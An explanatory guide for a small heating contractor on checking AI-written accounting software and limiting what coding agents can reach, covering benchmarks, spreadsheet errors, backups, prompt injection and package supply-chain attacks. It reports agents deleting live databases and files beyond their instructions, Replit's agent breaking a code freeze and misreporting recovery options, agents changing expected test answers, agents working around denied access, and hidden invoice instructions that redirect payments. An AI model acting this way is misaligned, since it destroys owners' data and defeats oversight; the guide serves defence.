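The 2.6% is less bad than it sounds, because the average task has about 14 criteria and the researchers chose tasks on which three earlier models had scored badly. A bookkeeper who got each criterion right 95% of the time, with random mistakes, would complete about half the tasks perfectly (0.95^14 ≈ 0.49), but would get only 0.3% of them perfect eight times in a row. It is more worrying that 93 of the 160 tasks were not fully solved by any model in any attempt.

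In a practice task that the researchers published, Muse Spark 1.1 had to check the account where a law firm records costs it advances to clients. The firm's own record and QuickBooks both showed a balance of zero, so the model correctly reported that they agreed. But both were missing $23,500 in fees that someone had booked as an ordinary expense instead of in this account.

By late November 2026, the top score had reached 71.5%, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*. Mercor had by then cut its test to 100 tasks, so this score is not comparable with the earlier one. Even the best models completed only a small share of tasks perfectly on the first attempt.

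AI does better on simple accounting tasks than on complex ones. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* reports that five general models sorted 2,000 transactions into categories more accurately than outsourced accountants did. The best model got 81% right, or 87% with extra set-up. Digits sells a competing product, which it scored at 97.8%. In *Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark*, DualEntry, another vendor, scored models above 90% on structured tasks and at 50% to 62% on complex ones. Spreadsheet work is among the harder tasks. In *Finch* (2025), GPT 5.1 Pro passed 38.4% of workflows drawn from companies' real files and emails.

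In all these tests the AI keeps the books itself, whereas the contractor's invoice app is a program that an AI wrote. Unlike a chatbot, which may vary, a program does the same arithmetic every Friday. When Herambourg, Siuda and Smietanska (2025) asked five chatbots everyday calculation questions, between 45% and 63% of the answers were right, and rounding caused 35% of the errors. The office manager should therefore have the agent write a program or a spreadsheet formula instead of asking it for the totals each week, although a mistake in the formula will be repeated every week.

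Fixed rules also seem to be better than agents at finding errors in the books. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, planted errors in the records of invented Brazilian companies. They scored each method by the expected fines for the errors it missed, plus R$250 for each false alarm. With clean scans, the best set of rules cost R$108 per company, while the best agent, helped by a simpler set of rules, cost R$5,699. With poor scans the costs were closer, at R$4,937 for the rules and R$5,986 for the agent, because the rules couldn't use amounts that the scanning software had misread.

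In a later round, the cheapest arrangement had the AI only copy out each page and left the checking to the rules. It cost less than letting the AI add its own findings for 54 of 60 companies, and never cost more. Theodoro and Theodoro regard all of this as exploratory, and their rules missed all 15 errors involving a delivery stamp with the month written as a word, which the agent caught. Still, the contractor can copy the arrangement cheaply by having an AI type the suppliers' bills into a spreadsheet and using ordinary formulas to check for duplicates and wrong totals.

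### How often people get spreadsheets wrong

A firm should compare an AI-written program with what it uses now, which is often a spreadsheet. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) summarises research on spreadsheets in real use. Raymond Panko, who studies human error, reviewed 13 studies and found that 94% of 88 spreadsheets contained at least one error. A later study of 50 spreadsheets found errors in 1.79% of 270,722 formulas.

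Even such a low rate per formula can make the final figure wrong, because a total depends on many cells. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) gives 1% to 5% as the expected share of cells that people get wrong. If 50 formulas feed into the price of a boiler and the errors are independent, the chance of a wrong price is about 40% at a 1% error rate (1 − 0.99^50) and 92% at a 5% rate. The real chance is lower, because errors cluster when people copy a faulty formula down a column. In the study of 50 spreadsheets, each mistake affected ten cells on average.

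Experience doesn't seem to help much. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports an experiment in which business students with at least 250 hours of practice made about as many errors as beginners. In *Thinking is Bad*, a paper for the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group (EuSpRIG), Panko (2008) argues that people also underestimate their own error rate and overestimate their ability to spot mistakes.

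These figures don't show whether an AI-written payroll program is worse than a home-made spreadsheet, because the spreadsheet studies count cells and the AI tests count tasks or criteria. But the figures are a good reason not to assume the owner's old spreadsheet is right whenever it disagrees with the new program.

### Six checks that need no code

No published study seems to have measured how many errors the usual accounting checks catch in AI-written programs. How each check works mostly determines which errors it can catch.

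| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer cases | Wrong rounding, rates and overtime rules; blanks treated as zero | Any situation nobody thought to include |
| A month in parallel with the old method | Faults in everyday work that nobody predicted | Year-end events; errors that both methods share |
| Control totals | Lost or doubled timesheets and invoices | Wrong rates; errors that cancel out |
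| Reconciliation with the bank | Double payments, missing payments, invented receipts | Wrong amounts that the firm really paid; costs in the wrong account |
| Payment limits | One huge payment, or a long run of repeats | Mistakes of an ordinary size |
| A second person to release payments | Strange payees, changed account numbers, odd amounts | Errors that look normal |

For the known-answer cases, the office manager takes perhaps 20 old invoices and payslips that the accountant has already checked. She enters the same jobs and hours into the app and compares the results to the penny. She should add some awkward cases and work out the answers by hand before she runs them:

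- three parts at 1.12 each
- a timesheet with Tuesday left blank
- a job that starts before a tax change and ends after it
- a callout that runs past midnight on a Sunday
- a refund for a pump that the customer sent back

### Why the agent's own tests are weak evidence

Agents usually write tests as they work, and they may report that every test has passed. Suppose the fitters' contracts give them overtime after 38 hours a week, but the agent assumes 40. It will write a program that pays no overtime for a 39-hour week, and a test that expects none. The test will pass because it contains the same mistake as the program.

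Agents can also misread test results. In *Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?*, Liang and Ho tested agents on building payment software. The agents often did very well, and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 92% on four tasks that involved both the server and the customer's screen. But some agents, when checking an update, submitted a customer number that didn't exist, received an error message, and concluded that the program was working. A better attempt created realistic test customers first. Asking agents to check their own work more may not help, since Tumpati and colleagues found that such prompts changed the share of correct balance sheets by at most 2.5 percentage points.

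Automatic tests are still useful if the office manager supplies the expected answers. The agent can turn her 20 invoices and payslips into tests and run them after every change. She should keep her own copy of the answers and compare it with the test results now and then, in case the agent has made a failing test pass by changing the expected answer.

### Running the old and new methods side by side

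For a month, the office manager keeps sending invoices and paying the fitters the old way, while the app processes the same jobs without sending anything. She lists every difference between the results and finds out which method was wrong. She has to enter everything twice, which is tedious in a firm with one office employee, but it tests the app on real jobs with all their oddities.

A month of checking is enough to find faults in routine calculations, but not faults that build up slowly or appear once a year. The best models on AccountingBench were nearly right after one month and badly wrong later. If an AI agent also posts entries to the books, somebody has to keep checking them each month. The office manager should rerun the test cases whose answers she knows when tax rates change, and run payroll in parallel again at the turn of the tax year.

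Errors are easier to correct if the firm finishes the comparison before its next tax return. In the UK, a firm that finds a VAT error before it sends the return can amend its records and note the reason, according to *How to correct VAT errors and make adjustments or claims*. Once it has sent the return, it has to follow a formal correction process and may also have to settle who pays any penalty.

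### Control totals and the bank statement

A control total is a count or sum that someone takes before data goes into a program and compares with what comes out. For example, seven fitters hand in 28 weekly timesheets over four weeks, and the office manager adds up 1,106 hours on a calculator. If the app reports 27 timesheets and 1,066 hours, it has lost a 40-hour timesheet. The comparison takes a few minutes and works just as well for the number and value of invoices.

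She should add up the hours from the fitters' own entries, not from the app's summary, because the app might leave the same timesheet out of both the payroll and the summary.

For the same reason, the bank statement should come straight from the bank's website, not through the app. Every payment on it should match one bill, and every receipt one invoice. A person should explain anything left over, rather than letting the agent adjust it. The law firm's missing $23,500 shows that two records can match and both be wrong, so the accountant still has to check that costs are in the right accounts.

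### Limits and a second person

Reconciliation finds a wrong payment only after the money has gone. A payment limit caps the loss in the meantime, but the bank should enforce it, since a faulty program might fail to apply its own limit. If the daily limit is $5,000 and the office manager checks the bank every Friday, a program that keeps repeating payments could send out $25,000 in a working week before she noticed, or about $5,000 if she checked every day.

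A second person can stop the payment before it goes out. Accountants call this separation of duties. *AccountAgent* (2026) describes an AI accounting system whose permissions prevent anyone in a single role from both recording and approving a transaction. At the contractor, the office manager would prepare the payments and the owner would release them in the bank's app with his own login. The coding agent should have neither person's login. If the owner spends his days in customers' boiler rooms, he needs to be able to approve payments from his phone, or he will end up giving the office manager his password.

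Most of the evidence that a second person catches errors comes from people building spreadsheets together. In one experiment in *Spreadsheet Errors*, 86% of students working alone produced a spreadsheet with an error, compared with 27% of groups of three. But an earlier experiment found a much smaller difference, 79% for individuals and 64% for groups of four. An owner who taps "approve" between jobs is also paying less attention than the participants in either experiment.

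Whoever approves a payment should read the supplier's bill rather than the agent's summary, and compare the amount and account number with the last payment to that supplier. If the account number is unfamiliar, they should call the supplier on the phone number the firm already has on file, because a fraudulent invoice can mislead an agent as well as a person.

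## Limiting what the agent can reach, change and delete

A fraudulent invoice can do damage through an agent only if the agent can act on it, for instance by changing a supplier's account number. The agent's own mistakes can also do damage only where it has access. An agent that is building an app or tidying the accounts works inside the firm's systems, where it can delete a folder or a database in seconds. The owner can't foresee every mistake, but he can decide what the agent can reach. The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task needs.

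### How an agent gets its access

A general agent such as Claude Code runs with the login of whoever starts it. If the office manager starts it on the office computer, it can usually open, change and delete the same files the manager can, including the customer list in the shared folder, without anyone having to decide to grant that access.

The agent can also find passwords and keys, which programs often keep in plain text files. An agent looking for the cause of an error will read those files. If the office manager once saved the hosting company's key in a folder so that the agent could set up a web address, the agent can use the same key months later for something else.

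The agent gains more access each time the owner connects it to another service. Claude for Small Business, for example, connects to Google Workspace and Microsoft 365, according to Quartz. Its limits on what each employee can access give little protection if the owner makes the connection, because his login lets him see and change everything. Access to email can also open the firm's other accounts, since many services will reset a password for anyone who can read the firm's inbox.

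### Jason Lemkin's live database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, an online community for software founders, was trying out Replit's agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It could do this because Replit did not yet automatically separate the database an agent works on from the one a business runs on.

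Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. SFist (2025) quotes another standing order, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", and says the agent also made up reports and user data. Both orders were only text in a conversation, and the agent had the access it needed to break them.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work, but he recovered the data himself. The Stack points out that Replit's beginner's guide already explained that rollbacks cover database changes. An owner who has just lost data should therefore stop the agent and ask the hosting company, because the agent may be wrong about what it has done and what can still be recovered.

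Keeping the live database separate would have prevented the loss whether or not the agent obeyed the freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced this separation within days, along with better rollbacks and a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and customer records. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder, Crane, is the most detailed account of the company's loss of production data on Friday 24 April 2026. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's test environment when a login failed. The agent set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, and found the token it needed in an unrelated file.

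Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it gave full access to the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider. The agent guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, but its single command deleted the live database in nine seconds. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane went back to a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the rental firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

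Written rules failed here too. The agent later quoted a rule that forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them. As quoted, the rule named only one programming tool's commands, so a very literal reader could argue that it didn't cover deleting a volume. Rules in a prompt generally have this weakness because nobody can list every harmful action in advance.

Some reports of the case need correcting. The Freedom of the Press Foundation blames the deletion partly on a decision to give the agent access to production, but by Crane's account nobody made that decision. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* said the backups had been wiped, which Crane believed at the time. A few days later, Railway announced in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that it had recovered all the data. Railway keeps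 its own off-site copies for disasters, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable.

Crane writes that every Railway token gives access to everything. Railway's Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one project or environment, but concedes that this option was not obvious when creating a token. Crane is still partly right, because the narrower tokens limit where someone can act but not what they can do there. A token created to change the live app's web address might still have let someone delete that app's database.

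PocketOS would have been safe if the agent had not had access to the token. A delay before deletion would also have helped. Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent's command bypassed the website and took effect at once. Railway has since applied the delay to such commands.

A host's delay in deleting a volume doesn't cover every accident. Another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, had erased the contents of a live database without deleting the volume that held it (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). The reply on Railway's forum was that nothing could be done unless the customer had made backups or switched them on.

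### Two losses on ordinary computers

The contractor could lose files in the same way even if no hosting company were involved. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that Claude Code deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes in September 2026. The user had told it to change only a test copy, according to Cross (2026) in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*. The agent mishandled Windows junctions, links that make a folder appear in a second place, and so reached the real files.

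On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes. No control on his own computer saved the files, but he got them back from Dropbox, which had kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them, as Cross explains.

These cases don't show how often agents delete things, and newer models seem to do it less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated offices with deliberately confusing instructions and similar-looking files. Without any extra rules, GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. But an owner who uses an agent every day gives it thousands of chances to delete something, and a single deletion may be enough to lose his records.

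### Text that an agent mistakes for an instruction

Prompt injection is text planted in an email, document or web page that an AI agent reads and follows as an instruction. It works because a language model receives its user's request and the contents of an invoice as one run of text and has to work out which parts are instructions. Suppose a criminal sends the contractor a bill containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to replace the supplier's account number. The office manager sees an ordinary bill, but if the agent reads it and can edit the supplier list, the firm's next payment may go to the criminal. A support email could similarly contain an instruction to send back a customer's records.

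Developers now publish how often such attacks succeed. The figures below come from OpenAI's system card, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which takes its figures from Anthropic's system card.

| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own hidden instructions, per attempt | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
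| OpenAI's own hidden instructions, per attempt | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Trajectory Labs, 720 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review | 5.83% |
| Trajectory Labs, 720 attempts | Claude Opus 5 with automatic review | 0% |

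In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Attacks can still work even if none succeeded in such a test. If the 720 attempts had been independent, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 0.4%, and it could be higher still because they were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. Anthropic commissioned that comparison, and OpenAI had updated its automatic review by the time Anthropic published it. The results from Gray Swan, a security company, may not all come from the same set of attacks, so the gap between Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra is uncertain.

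These rates also apply only when someone has planted an attack, and most bills for copper pipe contain none. They are therefore not the contractor's chance of suffering a breach, a caution that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives about OpenAI's earlier figures. But an attacker can send the same false bill to 10,000 firms. If an agent reads it at each one and 0.21% of the attempts work, the attack succeeds at 21 firms. What happens to those firms depends on what their agents can do. *Cyber* (2026), from the British accountants' body ICAEW, warns that an attacker could use a hacked agent to make payments or read confidential information.

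### Keeping the agent away from live systems

No study seems to have measured how many accidents each control prevents. The argument for using the controls is based on how they work and on incidents like these. Most of the controls don't require anyone to read code.

The agent should build and repair software in a test copy that has invented customers, its own database and its own secrets. Nothing in the test copy should give access to the live system. PocketOS had a test environment, but the token in a stray file let the agent reach the live system. The September user also had a test copy, but it was on the same computer as the real files.

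The office manager can check for herself whether the test copy and the live app have separate databases. She changes a fitter's name to "TEST" in the test copy and then looks at the live app. If "TEST" appears there, the two share a database, and she should stop the agent until someone has separated them. When a change is ready, she should make a backup and then publish the change herself.

The agent also needs its own account. On the office computer, this should be a user account without administrator rights that can open only one project folder. The contractor's IT company could set it up quickly, though a spare laptop with nothing else on it would be even simpler. If the agent also has its own login for each service, the service's records show which changes it made, and the owner can block its access without changing his own password.

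Many agents also offer a sandbox, a closed-off area where they can run commands without affecting the rest of the computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. The office manager will find this annoying and may be tempted to turn the sandbox off the first time a job fails.

The agent shouldn't choose its own permissions. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, it tried to use a role with full control of the account, and an automatic check stopped it. The contractor's IT company or office manager should pick the permission from the service's own menu.

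### Reading, paying and spending

Agents should have read-only access by default, which lets them look at records without changing or deleting them. For QuickBooks, the simplest way to do this is to give the agent a copy of the data instead of a login. The office manager can export the invoices to a file every Friday and put a copy in the agent's folder. If the agent garbles the copy, the books are unaffected. When a job requires changing records, the manager can grant that access for the one job and remove it afterwards.

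An agent with read-only access can still leak data. In OpenAI's simulated offices, GPT-6 Astra disclosed data it should have kept private in 4.5% of the tests, even when it had instructions on when to ask for approval. An agent that reads strangers' emails therefore shouldn't also be able to read the customer list.

The agent should have no authority to release payments. The same tests show why instructions are not enough for this:

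| Unauthorised transactions | Without the instructions | With the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

OpenAI designed the tests to cause mistakes, so ordinary office work should go wrong less often. But a better model with a clear rule still made some mistakes. If the agent has no bank login and the owner releases every payment himself, the agent can at worst show him a wrong bill.

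Spending caps cover services that charge by use, such as text messages, hosting and the AI itself. Suppose the invoice app sends reminders to the fitters at five cents each, and a fault makes it send ten a minute from six on Friday evening until eight on Monday morning. That is 37,200 messages, or $1,860. With $50 of prepaid credit and automatic top-up switched off, the messages would stop after 1,000. The office manager should check that a service stops at the limit, because some only send a warning email. If the service has no cap, the owner can pay with a separate card that has a low limit.

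### Backups and a timed restore

A backup protects the firm only if whatever destroys the original can't also destroy the copy. Crane's customer backups were on the same volume as the database, and he waited more than 30 hours without hearing whether Railway could recover anything. The contractor should keep a copy with a different company, under a login that the agent can't use. The IT company can hold that login. An external disk also works if someone unplugs it after each backup.

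File syncing copies a deletion to every device, so it is not enough on its own to protect files. Baude was lucky that Dropbox also keeps old versions. Many services delete old versions after a set period, and an agent signed in to the storage account might be able to delete them too.

The office manager can find out whether the backup works by restoring it once with a clock running:

1. She writes down the number of jobs in the live app, the total of last month's invoices and the latest entry.
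2. She asks the IT company to restore last night's backup to an empty test copy, never over the live app.
3. She notes how long it takes until she can open the app and print an invoice.
4. She compares the restored figures with her notes and checks how old the newest entry is.

The test shows her how long the firm would be without the app and how much work it would have to enter again. For the contractor, four hours without the app and the loss of one day's timesheets would be a nuisance, but if the app were down for three days and a month of timesheets were lost, the firm would have to pay seven fitters from memory. She should repeat the test perhaps twice a year and after any change of hosting company, since the backup may have stopped without anyone noticing.

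### Approval prompts

Many agents can ask for permission before they run a command, but this may give the owner less control than it seems to. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of these prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval.

In an experiment by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

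The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an owner whose own books are at risk. But they tested software for a living. The contractor's office manager would probably do no better, because she can't read the commands she would see.

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second AI checks each action and blocks the risky ones. It stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands. Auto mode has been the default in Claude Code on most paid plans since August 2026, and in late October Anthropic said it would extend it to most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic has an interest in this result, because customers get more from an agent that interrupts them less, but the gap is wide enough that the office manager should leave auto mode on. She should never choose the setting that skips all checks, although a quarter of interactive Claude Code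 sessions start in it.

Auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught six of those, so 110, or about one in ten of the total, would have passed both checks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Denying an agent access is safer than requiring approval because it doesn't depend on the owner still paying attention after clicking "yes" 60 times in an afternoon. A blocked agent may still look for another way in, though. OpenAI reports that when GPT-6 Astra ran into a barrier such as an "access denied" message in tests, it tried to get around it in 19% of the runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these situations were minor, and OpenAI had switched off its other safeguards. But the PocketOS agent did much the same when its login failed, so the owner has to remove stray passwords and access keys as well as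 block direct access.

Approval works better when the person understands what they are approving. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but an office manager can judge a plan written in ordinary language. She should ask for one before any large job, and ask specifically what the agent will delete.

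### The contractor's secrets

To apply this, the owner and the office manager can list every password and key an agent could use and consider the worst it could do with them. The secret scanner that looks for keys in the app's code can search the agent's folder too. It won't find passwords saved in a browser, so the agent shouldn't use the browser the office manager uses for her banking.

| Secret | The worst it allows | Replacement |
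|---|---|---|
| Office manager's computer login | Deleting or sending out every file she can open, including the key-safe codes | An account or spare laptop for the agent, with one project folder |
| QuickBooks login | Altering invoices and suppliers' account numbers | A weekly export, or a user who can only view reports |
| Office email password | Resetting the firm's other passwords and writing to customers in its name | A separate mailbox to which she forwards bills; the agent drafts replies and she sends them |
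| Bank login | Emptying the account | None; she downloads the statement herself |
| Key to the live app's database | Changing or erasing the fitters' hours | A key to the test database only |
| Hosting account | Deleting the app together with its backups | A token for the test project; she publishes changes herself |
| Account for the firm's web address | Sending the firm's visitors and email to someone else | None; the IT company makes the rare changes |
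| Text-message key | Running up a bill and sending false messages to the fitters | A separate key with $50 of prepaid credit |
| Backup login | Destroying the last good copy | None; the IT company keeps it |

The firm should first restrict the agent's access to the bank account and the office email, because the bank account holds the money and anyone with access to the email can get into most of the other accounts. Email is also the easiest place for strangers to plant instructions for the agent. If an employee forwards bills to the agent by hand, a person sees each one first, but they won't notice instructions hidden as white text on a white page.

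The replacements are less convenient because the agent's figures can be a week old and the office manager has to publish changes and send replies herself. In a firm with one office employee, she may eventually give the agent her own login to save time, so the owner should ask every few months which accounts the agent is using. Once the replacements work, the office manager should change every old password and cancel every old key, since the agent could still find copies.

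## Third-party code, plugins and the platforms themselves

A supply-chain attack reaches a firm through a package, plugin or service it relies on. A package that the agent installs can usually open the same files as the agent, including any that contain a password or key, so the contractor depends on strangers' code even when its own agent makes no mistakes.

### How one request installs hundreds of packages

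When the office manager asks for the invoice app, the agent might pick 20 packages, including ones to produce PDFs, handle logins and connect to the database. It downloads them from a registry, a public collection of packages. Most web apps use npm, the registry for JavaScript, while Python programs use PyPI. Each package lists other packages it needs, and the installer fetches those too, along with whatever they need in turn. Twenty packages can easily become several hundred, most of which neither the office manager nor the agent chose.

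Keyv, a small package for storing data, is a typical example. According to a Russian news report, *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), 1,703 other packages rely on it, and it has 154 million downloads a week. Many people whose apps contain Keyv have probably never heard of it.

A package can also include a script that runs during installation. A malicious script can steal passwords before the office manager opens the app, and deleting the app later doesn't undo the theft. npm now blocks some dangerous behaviour by default, but users still have to switch on other protections, as Aleinikov (2026) points out in *npm Supply Chain Attack Mitigation That Actually Works*.

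### Package names that a model invented

Language models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist, an error that researchers call package hallucination. Usually the installation fails and the agent tries something else. But an attacker who notices that models keep inventing the same name can register it and publish malicious code under it, a technique known as slopsquatting.

The first large study of the problem was *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript. About half of the requests were questions from a programmers' forum, and the rest were tasks based on descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from the install commands in the code and asked each model which packages the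 code and the task required. They then checked every name against lists of the packages on PyPI and npm.

Of the 2.23 million packages the models named, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. To see whether an attacker could predict these names, the researchers repeated 500 requests that had produced one, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the requests and never came back for 39%.

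Those models are now old, but newer ones do no better than the best of them. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same requests to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and checked the package names against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. For JavaScript, which the invoice app would probably use, 0.6% to 1.1% of the answers contained an invented name, compared with 3.9% to 5.9% for Python.

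Attackers seem to have used few of these names so far. Churilov found 2,282 invented names, and about six months later 25 of them (1.1%) had been registered. One of the 25 had contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers may have registered some of them to keep attackers out. The models also suggested at least 23 names of former malware packages that the registries had since removed.

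If about 1% of JavaScript requests produce an invented package name, and someone has registered about 1% of those names, roughly one request in 10,000 would lead to a registered package. That package might well be harmless. The true risk could be higher, because attackers would pick the names that come up most often, and because Churilov didn't count a name as invented if someone had already registered it. It could be lower, because an agent can look up a package before installing it.

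Checking that a package exists is only a partial safeguard. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the package names their detector flagged existed on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

The clearest case of attackers using invented names is PhantomRaven, a 2025 campaign on npm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages* reports that the attacker chose package names that AI models were likely to make up. npm removed the first 21 packages in August, but the attacker uploaded 80 more, which went undetected until Koi Security discovered the campaign in October. The packages looked harmless because the installer fetched the malicious part from the attacker's server. Nobody seems to have established how many victims installed one on an AI's advice.

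### Hijacked versions of real packages

Attackers reach far more computers by taking over a package that people already use than by publishing a new one. Databricks, a data and AI company, studied about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Hijacked packages made up 7% of them but more than 99% of the recorded download exposure, according to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* (2026). A download doesn't prove that anyone lost a password, but the gap is wide enough that hijacked packages are clearly the greater danger.

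The Shai-Hulud worm (malware that spreads by itself) shows how one theft can lead to many more. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for secrets, especially GitHub access tokens and keys to Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services, and sent them to the attacker. If it found a token for publishing on npm, it added itself to that programmer's own packages and published new versions, which infected the computers of people who installed them.

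The first wave ran from 15 to 18 September 2025 and compromised more than 500 npm packages, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), from the US cyber security agency CISA. A second wave began on 21 November and had compromised almost 500 packages by 25 November, according to *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025), from New Zealand's cyber security agency, the NCSC. BeyondMachines reports that the compromised packages included some from Zapier, a service that many small firms use to connect their programs.

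The LiteLLM attack was much shorter. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use many different AI models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions that stole cloud credentials, database passwords, keys to other services and cryptocurrency wallets, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*. They had got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used. Trivy had been hijacked five days earlier, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). The contractor's agent may also install scanners, and a hijacked scanner can let an attacker in.

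Accounts differ on how long the bad versions of LiteLLM were available. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* lists times almost three hours apart, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably the most reliable, because PyPI hosted the files and published a timeline. Three days later, the attackers hijacked Telnyx, a package that programs use for calls and text messages, and its bad versions stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

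ChainDrop, a variant of Shai-Hulud, spread in August 2026. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reports that it hit more than 400 packages with over two billion combined monthly installs. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day, gives a much higher count. One of the packages was Keyv. ChainDrop also wrote itself into the settings of Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and the code editor VS Code, so deleting the infected package might not remove it.

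### Skills and plugins for the agent

A skill is a text file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. A plugin may add skills, tools or connections to other services. Skills look like documentation, but an agent carries out the commands in them. Installing a stranger's skill therefore gives the stranger some control over the agent.

The best-known cases come from ClawHub, a marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. *The Agent Skill Supply Chain Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the number of malicious skills there rose from 341 to 824 by June 2026. The marketplace grew faster, from 2,857 skills to over 10,700, so the malicious share fell from about 12% to about 8%. Some malicious skills stole passwords, while others contained hidden instructions that took over the agent. A common trick was to tell the user to install a fake "prerequisite" that stole passwords.

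Snyk, a security company, checks skills for dangerous features and rates direct access to financial accounts as a medium risk, lower than careless handling of passwords. For a firm that wants help with its invoices, access to money could easily be the more serious risk.

A skill can be dangerous even if its author meant no harm. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes 47 AI-written skills that someone added to a public project in October 2025. At least two included instructions to run react-codeshift, a nonexistent package whose name a model had invented by merging the names of two real ones. The error had spread to 237 projects by January 2026, when Eriksen registered the name to keep attackers from taking it. The empty package then had one to four downloads on most days, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the skill.

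That is a small number, but an invented name can spread further. In an earlier test, a researcher registered huggingface-cli, another name that models had made up, and it drew more than 30,000 downloads in three months, according to Aikido, the security company where Eriksen works. Alibaba had copied the install command into its public instructions.

Agents also tend to trust a vendor's official instructions. In an interview quoted in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026), the researcher Alon Hertz said that "agents treat vendor docs as ground truth and don't question them," and that the people supervising the agents don't question the docs either. The office manager could hardly question them, since she can't tell a correct package name from a wrong one.

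### The Lovable fault

On 20 April 2026, a security researcher who posts as @weezerOSINT said that anyone with a free Lovable account could read other customers' projects. As few as five requests gave access to another user's source code and database credentials, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. The researcher also read a project's full chat history and said it contained people's names, email addresses and dates of birth. Sifted reports that screenshots appeared to confirm this.

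The researcher had first reported the fault on 3 March. According to the researcher, whom The Stack quotes, Lovable then protected new projects but left existing ones open. In a test on the day of the announcement, Lovable refused access to a project created in April. The same request to an older project, which its owner had edited ten days before, returned the complete source code.

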